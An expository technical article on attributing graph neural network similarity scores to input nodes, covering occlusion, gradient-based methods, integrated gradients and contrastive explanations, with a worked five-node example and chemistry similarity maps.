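# Explaining similarity scores of graph neural networks by highlighting influential input nodes

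## Similarity scores from graph neural networks and what an explanation of one says

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, made up of nodes, edges that join pairs of nodes, and usually a list of numbers for each node, called its features. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the features record which words a paper contains. Cora, a standard citation benchmark, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 links and 1,433 features per paper. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. A GNN computes an embedding, a vector of a dozen to a few hundred numbers, for each node or for the whole graph.

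Comparing two embeddings gives a similarity score. A search tool can use it to rank papers by similarity to a query paper, and a chemist can use it to look for molecules that resemble a known one. If two papers score 0.9, the score does not show whether shared vocabulary or shared citations produced it. Explaining the score means working out which input nodes, edges or features raised it and which lowered it. Most explanation methods for GNNs came from work on classification. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs*, Daza, Chu and colleagues (2024) treated node similarity as a separate problem and found that some of the established methods work much better for it than others.

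### Message passing

Nearly all GNNs rely on message passing. In each round, every node collects its neighbours' current vectors, combines them by a rule that ignores their order (a sum, a mean or a maximum), and merges the result with its own vector. The same rule applies at every node, so one trained model can run on graphs of any size and shape. Bahi (2026) notes in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that after k rounds, a node has incorporated information from everything within k steps. In a model with L layers, the nodes within L steps of a node make up the receptive field of its embedding. The features of a node outside both receptive fields cannot affect the similarity score between two embeddings, which narrows the search for an explanation.

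The best-known version is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here the rows of $H^{(l)}$ are the node vectors after l layers, and $H^{(0)}$ is the matrix of input features. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix gives $\tilde{A} = A + I$, which links every node to itself so that its new vector depends partly on its current one. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's number of links, including the self-link. $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights learned in training, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

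For a single node i, the formula multiplies the vector of each neighbour j, and of i itself, by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the link counts of the two nodes. It then adds up the results, multiplies the sum by the weight matrix and applies σ. A neighbour with many links therefore counts for less than a neighbour with few. The weighting also means that a link just outside the receptive field can still matter slightly, because it changes the link count of a node inside.

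### Two scores and a small example

Write $z_i$ and $z_j$ for the embeddings of two nodes. The two usual similarity scores are the dot product and the cosine similarity:

$$z_i^\top z_j = \sum_k z_{ik} z_{jk}, \qquad \cos(z_i, z_j) = \frac{z_i^\top z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}.$$

The dot product of two vectors grows with their lengths and with how closely their directions match. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths and always lies between −1 and 1.

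This five-node graph, adapted from *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Borile, Perotti and Panisson, 2023), is small enough to check by hand. Node a has links to x, y and z, and node b has no links. The model uses one round of message passing, with no trained weights or nonlinearity. A node's embedding is its own features plus the mean of its neighbours' features.

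| Node | Neighbours | Features | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x, y, z | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| b | none | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x | a | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| y | a | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| z | a | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |

The features of x, y and z average to (0.5, 0.5), so a moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), while b stays at (1, 0). The dot product of a and b is 1, and their cosine similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.707. Borile and colleagues used the cosine and chose the features so that the right answer is known in advance. Node x has the same features as b and moves the embedding of a towards b. Node y is at a right angle to b and moves a away from it, and z points in the direction a already had.

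### Embeddings without labels

The example has nothing to train, but a real GNN does, and data sets rarely include correct similarity scores to train it on. Researchers therefore use a substitute task that needs only the graph. The graph autoencoder from Kipf and Welling's *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (2016) learns embeddings whose dot products reproduce the adjacency matrix, so that linked nodes score high and unlinked nodes low. *Deep Graph Infomax* (Veličković, Fedus and colleagues, 2018) instead trains node embeddings to agree with a summary vector of the whole graph, using embeddings from a corrupted copy as negative examples. GRACE, a contrastive method from *Deep Graph Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020), randomly corrupts the graph in two different ways, then pulls a node's two embeddings together and separates them from those of other nodes.

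What "similar" means depends on which of these tasks the model was trained on. A graph autoencoder gives two nodes a high similarity score if it predicts that they are likely to share an edge. Deep Graph Infomax can give similar embeddings to nodes that play the same structural role, even if they are far apart in the graph.

Training can also contribute less than it seems to. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio, 2026) compared trained GCNs with the same networks before training and with a fixed recipe that averages features over neighbours twice and learns no encoder. On Cora, a classifier reached 73.2% accuracy on the untrained embeddings, 80.1% on the trained ones (averaged over eight label-free training methods) and 82.0% on the fixed averages. The trained average was below the fixed recipe on all six main benchmarks, although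 a single method chosen and tuned on validation data beat the recipe on three. These results are for classification, not similarity, so they do not transfer directly, but they give reason to suspect that an explanation of a similarity score will often reflect neighbourhood averaging, which the architecture supplies before any training.

### Two nodes, two graphs, or a possible link

When a similarity score compares two nodes in the same graph, their receptive fields may overlap. A node in the overlap contributes to both embeddings, so it can affect the score through either embedding or both.

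Comparing two separate graphs takes one more step, a readout that pools all the node vectors of a graph into one embedding, for instance by summing or averaging them. Many models use a Siamese encoder, meaning one network applied separately to both graphs, so each input node contributes to only one of the two embeddings. *Scaling Graph Similarity Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (Tüzen, Langseth and Nørvåg, 2026) built such a model and ran it on graphs of more than 150,000 nodes, partly because the model encodes each graph once and can reuse the result. Other models compare the nodes of the two graphs during encoding, so a graph's embedding, and any explanation of that embedding, depends on which graph it is compared with. Whole-graph embeddings can also be trained without labels, as in *InfoGraph* (2019), which trains a graph's embedding to share as much information as possible with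 the embeddings of its parts.

A link probability also starts from two node embeddings. The model passes their dot product s through the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1; for a and b the result is about 0.73. The sigmoid keeps the order of the scores but not their spacing. A rise in the dot product from 5 to 6 moves the probability only from 0.993 to 0.998, so a node that matters a good deal to the dot product can look negligible in the probability. Link prediction also concerns a yes-or-no fact, since the edge either exists or does not. Explanations of link predictions are therefore not interchangeable with explanations of similarity, though the two are closely related and much of the available evidence comes from link prediction.

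Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Reconsidering the Performance of GAE in Link Prediction* that a well-tuned graph autoencoder matches far more elaborate models at link prediction. But graph autoencoders embed the two end nodes separately and can miss how they relate to each other, a known limitation that *A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction* (2026) also describes. If two nodes occupy symmetrical positions and have the same features, they get the same embedding, and a third node gets the same score with both, even when it is right next to one of them. The score then doesn't reflect how the nodes relate, so an explanation of the score can't show this either.

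### A number with no label, computed from two inputs

An explanation of a classifier can show which part of a graph is enough to keep the predicted label, such as "neural networks" for a paper. A similarity score, such as a cosine of 0.707, has no label to keep. As Daza and colleagues point out, similarity is continuous, and in the label-free setting there is no correct value to compare it with. Models like that of Tüzen and colleagues do have a training target, the graph edit distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one graph into the other), but this is also a number rather than a class.

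Searching for the part of the graph that preserves the score can also produce a badly misleading explanation. Without any neighbours, node a would have the embedding (0.5, 0.5), and its cosine with b would still be 0.707. A search for the smallest subgraph with the same cosine could return only a and b, leaving out x and y, whose effects are real but cancel. A useful explanation of a similarity score therefore has to show whether each node raises or lowers the score.

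The score also depends on two inputs at once. Ma and colleagues show what this means for a linear model, one without the nonlinear function σ. There, the embedding of i is a weighted sum of the features $x_p$ of nodes p in its neighbourhood, with weights $\alpha_{ip}$, and the embedding of j is a similar sum over nodes q with weights $\beta_{jq}$. Multiplying out gives

$$z_i^\top z_j = \sum_p \sum_q \alpha_{ip}\,\beta_{jq}\,\left(x_p^\top x_q\right).$$

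Each term corresponds to a pair of nodes, p and q, one a neighbour of i and the other a neighbour of j. When p and q are the same node, the term reflects a neighbour that i and j share. If all nodes have orthogonal feature vectors of length one, the score reduces to a weighted count of shared neighbours.

In the small graph, b is the only node on its side, so the sum has four terms. Node a's own features contribute 0.5, x contributes 1/3, y contributes 0 and z contributes 1/6, for a total of 1. If the features of b change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the total is still 1, but x's contribution drops to 0 and y's rises to 1/3, although x and y themselves have not changed. Whether x matters for a therefore depends on what a is compared with. A node that raises a's similarity to b may have no effect on a's similarity to something else, or may lower it.

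### Attributions, baselines and masks

The four contributions just listed are attributions. An attribution is a number assigned to one part of the input for its contribution to one output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines the attribution of a function $F$ at an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, relative to a baseline $x'$, as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. Here $F$ is the similarity score.

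The baseline is the reference input that stands for "nothing there". Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the supposed cause had been absent. A network needs some concrete input to represent that absence. For image models it is often a black image, and they advise choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero. On a graph, setting all features to zero is the obvious candidate. It gives a dot product of 0 but leaves the cosine undefined, since the formula then divides by zero. (Deleting a node outright is a different operation and can give a different answer.)

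Attributions are complete if they add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution a meaning. The 1/3 for node x is a third of a point of dot product, not just a rank. But completeness does not determine how the score is divided among the nodes. The split above held b fixed and divided the whole score among a and its neighbours. Giving b half the credit and halving the rest would leave 0.5 for b, 0.25 for a, 1/6 for x, 0 for y and 1/12 for z, which also adds up to 1. Further axioms can single out one formula, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such results fix the class of permitted methods in advance.

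A mask is a set of weights from 0 (drop) to 1 (keep) on a graph's edges, nodes or features. These weights look like attributions but give less information, because they can't show that a part lowers the score. Borile and colleagues encountered this limitation on their version of the small graph. Integrated Gradients, a method with signed output, gave the edge to x a positive value and the edge to y a negative one. GNNExplainer, which learns a mask, recovered only part of this pattern.

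### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes, while its plausibility is how well it convinces a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the two must be kept separate. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of the prediction, which may be worse than no explanation.

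The small graph shows how easily an explanation can be persuasive without being true of the model. The sentence "Nodes a and b are similar partly because a is linked to x, which has exactly the features of b" is persuasive, and it is true for this model's dot product. If a different model ignored edges and compared raw features, the dot product would be 0.5, all of it from a's own features. The same sentence would then be false but just as persuasive. Readers cannot distinguish the two cases from the sentence alone. Completeness does not help either, because any list of numbers with the right total is complete.

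Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. The alternative is to test the explanation against the model, for instance by changing the graph and recomputing the score. They also note that explanations which assign one importance value to each part of the input assume that the parts contribute independently. A similarity score violates this assumption by construction, since every term in the double sum multiplies something from one side by something from the other, so a list of highlighted nodes is at best an approximation. Jacovi and Goldberg expect such approximations to fail on some inputs whatever the method, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than whether it is faithful at all.

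## Choosing the score, the unit and what it means to remove a node

The most direct way to measure a node's contribution to a similarity score is to remove the node, run the model again and see how much the score changes. The result depends on several choices: which score to explain, what to compare it with, whether the other embedding may change too, whether to remove nodes, edges or features, and what removal means in a graph. In the five-node graph above, these choices determine whether node y counts as harmful or irrelevant.

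### Leave-one-out removal

Leave-one-out removal, also known as occlusion, comes from work on image classifiers, where it meant blanking out part of a picture. For a score s, a graph G and a node p, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{occ}(p) = s(G) - s(G \setminus p).$$

A positive value means p was raising the score, and a negative value means p was lowering it. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for edges and treats it as the simplest baseline of its kind. The trained weights stay fixed. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) contrasts occlusion with *leave-one-covariate-out*, a similar-sounding method that measures how useful a feature is for training a type of model. That is of little help in explaining a score from an existing model.

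Removing nodes one at a time takes one run per node, plus one for the intact graph. At most, the nodes in the two receptive fields and those linked to them need testing. A run on the whole altered graph also recomputes every embedding, so it can be used for comparisons with any number of partners. Removing nodes in combination can take far more runs, since thirty nodes form 435 pairs and more than a billion subsets. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, consider even one-at-a-time removal too computationally demanding for the large language-processing graphs they study.

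### Deleting a node or zeroing its features

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) explains that removal-based methods differ in how they remove information and how they summarise the effect. Leave-one-out summarises the effect as a simple difference but leaves open how to remove the node. One way is to delete it, which *Efficient GNN Explanation via Learning Removal-based Attribution* (2023) defines as keeping the other nodes and the edges among them. Another is to set the node's features to zero and keep its edges.

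In the small graph, removing a neighbour of a leaves b at (1, 0). The scores of a and b after each removal are as follows.

| Removed | Cosine, link deleted | Cosine, features zeroed | Dot product, link deleted | Dot product, features zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 1 |
| x | 0.514 | 0.555 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| y | 0.857 | 0.832 | 1.25 | 1 |
| z | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.833 |

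Deleting the link to x leaves two neighbours, whose mean is (0.25, 0.75), so a moves to (0.75, 1.25). Setting x's features to zero leaves three neighbours. Their features have the same sum as when the link is deleted, but the model divides it by three instead of two, so a moves to (0.667, 1).

More generally, if a node has n neighbours with mean features m, deleting neighbour p shifts the mean by $(m - x_p)/(n-1)$, while zeroing p shifts it by $-x_p/n$. Deletion therefore compares p with the neighbourhood average, while zeroing compares it with a node whose features are all zero. The features of z equal the average, so deleting z changes nothing, whichever score we use. Node y adds nothing to the dot product but makes up a third of the mean, so deleting it raises the weights of x and z from a third to a half each.

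Either method can be right, depending on the question. Deletion is needed to find what the score would be if a citation were missing. Zeroing is better suited to dividing up the existing score, at least for the dot product. Zeroing a, x, y and z in turn gives the four attributions from the previous section, which add up to the whole score, whereas the changes from deleting the three links cancel out.

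If the model summed neighbours' features instead of averaging them, blanking a node's features and deleting the node would give the same result in this graph. A GCN has a milder form of the mean's problem, because deleting a node lowers its neighbours' link counts and so raises the weight of whatever they still receive. In a two-layer model, the operations also differ because a node with blank features still passes on what it collects from its own neighbours, while deletion cuts that route. A paper with uninformative text that connects node a to a relevant group of papers can therefore score close to zero when its features are blanked and high when it is deleted.

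Deletion can produce graphs unlike any in the training data, in which case the change in score may reflect the model's unreliability on unfamiliar graphs more than the node's contribution. Schlichtkrull and colleagues observe that many edges matter only for normalisation, and that a GNN trained on well-connected nodes may become unstable when nodes have few links. Their method therefore leaves the edge in place and replaces its message with a learned baseline vector.

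### Dot product or cosine

With features zeroed, node y leaves the dot product unchanged but lowers the cosine, while node z raises the dot product by 1/6 and leaves the cosine unchanged. The cosine ignores length, so it doesn't change when z makes the vector a longer without turning it. Node y also makes a longer, but in a direction that b lacks, which turns a away from b. The choice between the scores therefore depends on whether length should count as similarity.

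In graph autoencoders, the length of an embedding carries relevant information, contrary to the assumption that *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) attributes to cosine similarity. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Augmented Graph AutoEncoders for Link Prediction*, found that nodes with more links tend to get longer embeddings. Training rewards a high dot product for every linked pair, and once two embeddings are less than 90 degrees apart, lengthening them can easily raise it. This effect accumulates over a node's links. For models based on matrix factorisation, *Mochi* (2026) gives the length as roughly the square root of the number of links.

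An embedding's length also affects how well the model works. Liu and colleagues lengthened the embeddings of poorly connected nodes by adding self-links to the training objective. On Cora, the share of true test links that ranked in the top 20 against false ones rose from 59.3% to 70.6%. So an explanation of a dot product may highlight nodes that make a hub's embedding long, which raises its score with many other nodes, when the user wanted to know what the two papers have in common.

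Cosine removes that effect but can introduce another. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender models that learn one set of embeddings for users and another for items. With a common form of regularisation, one can multiply a coordinate by any constant in the user embeddings and divide it by the same constant in the item embeddings. This changes the cosines between items but not the predictions. In an extreme case, the cosine between any two different items is zero. A different regularisation, which penalises the two sets separately, removes this freedom.

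The exact argument doesn't apply to a graph autoencoder, which uses the same embeddings on both sides of the product and so can't stretch one side while shrinking the other. Steck and colleagues still expect similar problems in deep models, where regularisation at different layers unintentionally rescales coordinates. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) responds that the problem comes from training with one score and comparing with another. If training keeps all embeddings at length one, the freedom to rescale disappears, and cosine and Euclidean distance rank neighbours identically. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Steck and colleagues also recommend training on the cosine if one intends to use it.

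If a search tool already ranks its results by one score, that is the score to explain, even if it has defects. Daza and colleagues chose cosine because it is standard in fast search over embeddings. If no score has been fixed yet, the one used in training is safer. Cosine also makes some explanation methods less reliable. Borile and colleagues found that attributions matched the known answer far less well with a cosine decoder than with a dot product, partly because dividing by the embeddings' lengths pushes many attributions towards zero.

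### Similar to this node rather than that one

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. The literature on explanation calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil, and *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) phrases the question as "Why P rather than Q?" The answer depends on the foil. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), thirst explains why someone drank water rather than nothing, but not why they drank water rather than tea.

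For similarity, the foil is a second partner. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, explain an input x by its average similarity to a chosen set C (the corpus) minus its average similarity to a set of foils F:

$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \cos(x, c) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \cos(x, f).$$

Here cos(x, c) is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The result is a single number, so any attribution method for ordinary scores also works on it. With one node in each set and the dot product as the score, it reduces to $z_i^\top(z_j - z_k)$. Attributing this difference to the input nodes helps explain why i is closer to j than to k.

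Suppose the small graph had a sixth node c, with no links and the features (0, 1). Its dot product with a is 1, the same as b's. With zeroing, x contributes 1/3 to the score with b and nothing to the score with c, and y does the reverse. In the contrast, x gets +1/3 and y gets −1/3, while z and a's own features drop out because they contribute equally to both scores. Node y, which was neutral when only b was considered, is now the reason b does not score higher than c.

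A random sample of nodes can also serve as the foil, which is useful with link-prediction models. *Mochi* notes that in graphs where linked nodes tend to share properties, the embeddings lie in a narrow cone. Nearly all pairs then have a positive score, and much of each score is common to all pairs. Subtracting the average similarity to random nodes removes much of this common part.

The evidence that contrast helps comes from images. Lin and colleagues blurred X-rays, then restored the pixels in order of their attribution and tracked the probability of the corpus class. With Integrated Gradients, the area under the curve was 0.807 for the contrastive score and 0.631 for plain similarity to the image itself. On small photographs, the contrastive score did slightly worse than plain similarity, at 0.386 against 0.403.

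### Whether the partner may change

When a Siamese encoder compares two separate graphs, removing a node changes only one embedding, but when the score compares two nodes in the same graph, removing a node that lies in both receptive fields changes both embeddings. Daza and colleagues recompute both after each intervention. The alternative is to freeze one embedding at its original value.

To see the difference, add a link between b and x. Node b's embedding becomes (2, 0), and its dot product with a becomes 2. Zeroing x moves a to (0.667, 1) and b to (1, 0), and the score drops by 1.333. With b frozen, the drop is only 0.667. With a frozen instead, it is 1. The two one-sided drops add up to 1.667, which is more than the real drop. If removing a node takes u away from one embedding and v away from the other, the dot product falls by

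$$u^\top z_j + z_i^\top v - u^\top v.$$

The first two terms are the one-sided effects. The last corrects for counting twice what the node contributes to both sides, here 1/3.

Shared nodes tend to matter most. In *A Topological Perspective on Demystifying GNN-Based Link Prediction Performance* (2023), the dot product of a shared neighbour's vector with itself centred on 64, while that of two different neighbours' vectors centred on 0. Freezing the partner's embedding would therefore understate the influence of shared nodes. Freezing still suits a search tool that stores an index of embeddings and recomputes only the query's. Recomputing both embeddings is better for finding out what the model would have produced without the node.

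Deleting either of the two compared nodes leaves no score to measure, so the only options for them are to zero their features or cut their links.

### Nodes, edges or features

Readers usually want explanations in terms of nodes, because a node represents something they can name, such as a paper or an atom. Many GNN explanation methods score edges instead. Daza and colleagues attribute similarity to edges. Borile and colleagues score edges and node features separately, and they describe combining the two as an open problem.

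The usual way to turn edge scores into node scores is to add up the scores of all edges that touch a node. Scoring edges by deletion, with the cosine of a and b as the similarity, gives +0.193 for the edge to x, −0.150 for the edge to y and 0 for the edge to z. Nodes x, y and z get the same scores as their edges. Node a gets the sum, about 0.04, which makes it look almost irrelevant even though every message in the comparison ends at a. Taking absolute values first would avoid this cancellation, but it would discard the signs and favour nodes with many edges. Each edge also counts at both ends, so the node scores add up to twice the total of the edge scores.

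Edge scores leave out some information. Node b has no edges, so it gets no score, though it is half of the comparison. The scores also miss a's own features, which supply half of the dot product without passing along any edge. Adding the scores for an edge's two directions hides which node was the source. *Exploring Faithful Rationale for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Salience-Aware Graph Learning* (2022) gives each direction its own weight, because a node that is useful for updating its neighbour need not benefit from that neighbour in return.

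Converting node scores to edge scores can also mislead. *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2020) compares node-based methods with an edge-based one by giving each edge the sum of its two end nodes' scores. An edge between two important nodes then ranks high even if the model doesn't use it. Feature scores convert to node scores more cleanly because each feature value belongs to exactly one node, though positive and negative scores for words in the same paper can still cancel. If the question is about nodes, it is better to remove whole nodes, or all of a node's features at once, than to convert scores afterwards.

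### Nodes that back each other up

Leave-one-out removal can miss the influence of redundant nodes, and none of these choices fully fixes that. Suppose a has only two neighbours, x and an exact copy of it, w, both with features (1, 0). The embedding of a is (1.5, 0.5), and its cosine with b is 0.949. Deleting only x or only w changes nothing, because the mean of the neighbours is still (1, 0). Deleting both lowers the cosine to 0.707. Each node therefore gets an attribution of zero, although together they account for the entire rise from 0.707 to 0.949.

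*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the general case, in which two inputs play the same critical role, the model needs only one of them, and leave-one-out therefore gives zero to both. Zeroing the features only partly helps here. Zeroing those of x or w alone lowers the cosine by 0.054, while zeroing both lowers it by 0.242, more than twice the sum of the single drops. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also warn that removing inputs one at a time underestimates contributions where the output has saturated.

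In a citation network this is likely to be common, since a paper often cites several others on the same subject with similar vocabulary. A low leave-one-out score therefore shows that the similarity score depends little on a node as long as the others are present. A simple check is to remove all the low-scoring nodes together. If the similarity score changes a lot, some of them scored low only because others in the group were still present.

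### Similarity maps in chemistry

Chemists used leave-one-out removal to explain similarity scores before GNNs became common. Riniker and Landrum's *Similarity maps* (2013) applies it to molecular fingerprints, which are lists of bits or counts recording a molecule's structural features, such as an atom and its surroundings. The paper compares fingerprints by Dice similarity, which for bits is twice the number of shared features divided by the number in one molecule plus the number in the other. An atom's weight is the original similarity minus the similarity after removing the bits the atom sets. The map colours an atom green if its removal lowers the similarity, pink if it raises it and grey if nothing changes. Riniker and Landrum credit a similar approach to Franke and colleagues, who removed features from a molecule and measured the change in a trained classifier's output.

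The unit is the atom, and the reference molecule stays fixed. Removing an atom means clearing its features while leaving it in the molecule. The test case was a set of molecules that bind to the dopamine D3 receptor. In one of them, the maps marked a nitrogen-containing ring (piperazine) and the carbon chain attached to it as the main sources of similarity to the reference.

Some carbons in the same molecule were colored differently depending on the type of fingerprint. Their basic atom type occurs nine times in this molecule and eleven times in the reference. In a count fingerprint, removing one carbon lowers the count from nine to eight, which barely reduces the similarity. In a bit fingerprint, removing one carbon clears the bit, as if all nine had been removed. These carbons also set a second feature that the reference lacks, so removing it raises the similarity. With counts, this increase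 outweighs the decrease, so the carbons turn pink. With bits, the two effects cancel and the carbons stay neutral.

An amide group also changed colour between the two maps because the shorter bit fingerprint happened to store one of the amide's features in the same position as part of the carbon chain. The map accurately reflected a score in which two unrelated structures counted as the same feature.

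Comparing colours between maps can also mislead, because Riniker and Landrum divide the weights in each map by the largest one. For the molecule just described, the largest weight was 0.028 with one fingerprint and about six times as much, 0.176, with another, yet both appear at full strength.

The method is now part of RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, and *Deep clustering of small molecules at large-scale* uses that implementation. The method also works on classifiers, and *NP-Scout* uses it to colour atoms by whether they make a molecule look like a natural product or a synthetic one. A fingerprint records which atoms set which bits, but message passing in a GNN mixes each atom's features into its neighbours' vectors. Applying the method to a GNN therefore requires clearing the atom's features at the input and recomputing the whole embedding.

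## Scoring nodes with gradients and Shapley values

Leave-one-out removal needs one run of the model per node, and it can give a score of zero to nodes that duplicate each other. Gradients score every node in a single backward pass through the network. Shapley values handle duplicate nodes by testing nodes in many combinations, which takes much more computation. Both methods work well with the dot product, but gradients work badly with cosine similarity, for a reason that can be proved in a few lines.

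We can again use the five-node graph to check the numbers, with one simplification. Node a's embedding is its own features plus a third of the sum of the features of x, y and z, and the divisor stays at 3 even if we weaken an edge or remove a node's features.

### Gradients and gradient times input

The gradient of a score s with respect to the features $x_p$ of node p gives how fast the score rises as each feature increases. To compute it, one runs the model, calculates the score from the two embeddings, and uses backpropagation, as in training, but continues it back to the input features. This takes a small multiple of the time needed for one run, however many nodes there are.

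Since b is (1, 0), its dot product with a is a's first coordinate. The gradient is (1, 0) for a's own features and (1/3, 0) for each of x, y and z. A small increase in the first feature would raise the score by the same amount at any of the three neighbours, so the plain gradient doesn't distinguish x from y. It measures how the score would respond to a small change in a node's features, not how much the existing features contribute.

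Gradient times input does. It multiplies each feature by its slope and adds up the results within a node:

$$g(p) = x_p^\top \, \nabla_{x_p} s.$$

This gives 0.5 for a, 0.333 for x, 0 for y and 0.167 for z, the same values as zeroing each node's features in turn. In citation networks, a word that a paper lacks has the value 0, so it always scores 0, even if the model relies on its absence.

Edges can be scored the same way, because the GCN formula also accepts fractions in the adjacency matrix and the score therefore has a gradient with respect to each edge. Daza and colleagues use this gradient to explain cosine similarity. They take a positive gradient to mean that the edge raises the score and a negative one to mean that it lowers it. An existing edge has weight 1, so its gradient times input equals its gradient. In the example, this value is 0.333 for the edge to x, 0 for the edge to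 y and 0.167 for the edge to z.

These numbers depend on the fixed divisor. If the model recomputed the mean as edge weights changed, the slopes would be 1/6, −1/6 and 0, because strengthening one edge would weaken the others. Node y would go from irrelevant to harmful, as it did when deletion replaced zeroing. Edge gradients in a GCN similarly depend on whether the gradient passes through the link counts or treats them as constants, and anyone reporting these gradients should say which.

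Both methods use only the slope at the actual input, which can mislead if the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the one-input network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both methods give the only input no credit.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

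$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In practice, one picks evenly spaced points on the line, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients and multiplies by the distance from the baseline. For the network above, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole rise. Integrated gradients is complete in general, so one can check whether enough points were used by comparing the total with the difference in score. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, the method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

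Integrated gradients sometimes needs only one gradient evaluation. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) considers networks without biases, the constants that layers add to their outputs. If such a network uses ReLU, doubling the input doubles the output. More generally, suppose that multiplying the input by α multiplies the score by $\alpha^k$, with k at least 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero then equals gradient times input divided by k. With one embedding held fixed, the dot product has k = 1, so the two methods agree exactly. The levelling-off in the one-input network depended on its biases. Hesse and colleagues found that removing the biases reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the two applications they tried.

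If the features on both sides shrink together, k is 2. Gradient times input then gives b a score of 1 and leaves the other four scores unchanged, so the scores total 2, twice the actual dot product. Halving every score restores the earlier split, in which b got half the credit, but the split now follows from a rule instead of a free choice.

The result of integrated gradients depends on the baseline, and the path passes through inputs that the model has never seen. When the method is applied to edges, for example, the path includes graphs in which every citation has 40% strength. Duval and Malliaros (2021), in *GraphSVX*, describe a similar problem with learned masks, whose fractional values deform the adjacency matrix and can introduce new meaning into the graph. Integrated gradients also follows a straight line, although many other paths give complete attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues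 argued that only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* reports later counterexamples to their uniqueness claims and proposes other sets of axioms that do uniquely identify the method.

### Explaining an embedding with no label

All of these methods need a single number to explain, while an encoder outputs a vector whose coordinates have no individual meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, turn the vector into a number by taking its dot product with a fixed copy of itself. For an encoder f and an input x, they define

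$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = f(x)^\top f(\tilde{x}),$$

where x stays fixed and $\tilde{x}$ varies, and apply an existing attribution method to $g_x$ at $\tilde{x} = x$. Coordinates with larger values count for more. The attribution method must be linear, meaning that its scores for a sum of functions are the sums of its scores for each. If it is also complete, the scores add up to the squared length of the embedding, minus a constant for the baseline.

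For node a, the fixed copy is (1, 1), and the scores are 1 for a's own features and 1/3 for each of x, y and z. Nodes x and y get equal scores because they contribute equally to the embedding. To explain similarity to b instead, we replace the fixed copy of a with the embedding of b. This small extension of the original definition again gives scores of 0.5, 0.333, 0 and 0.167.

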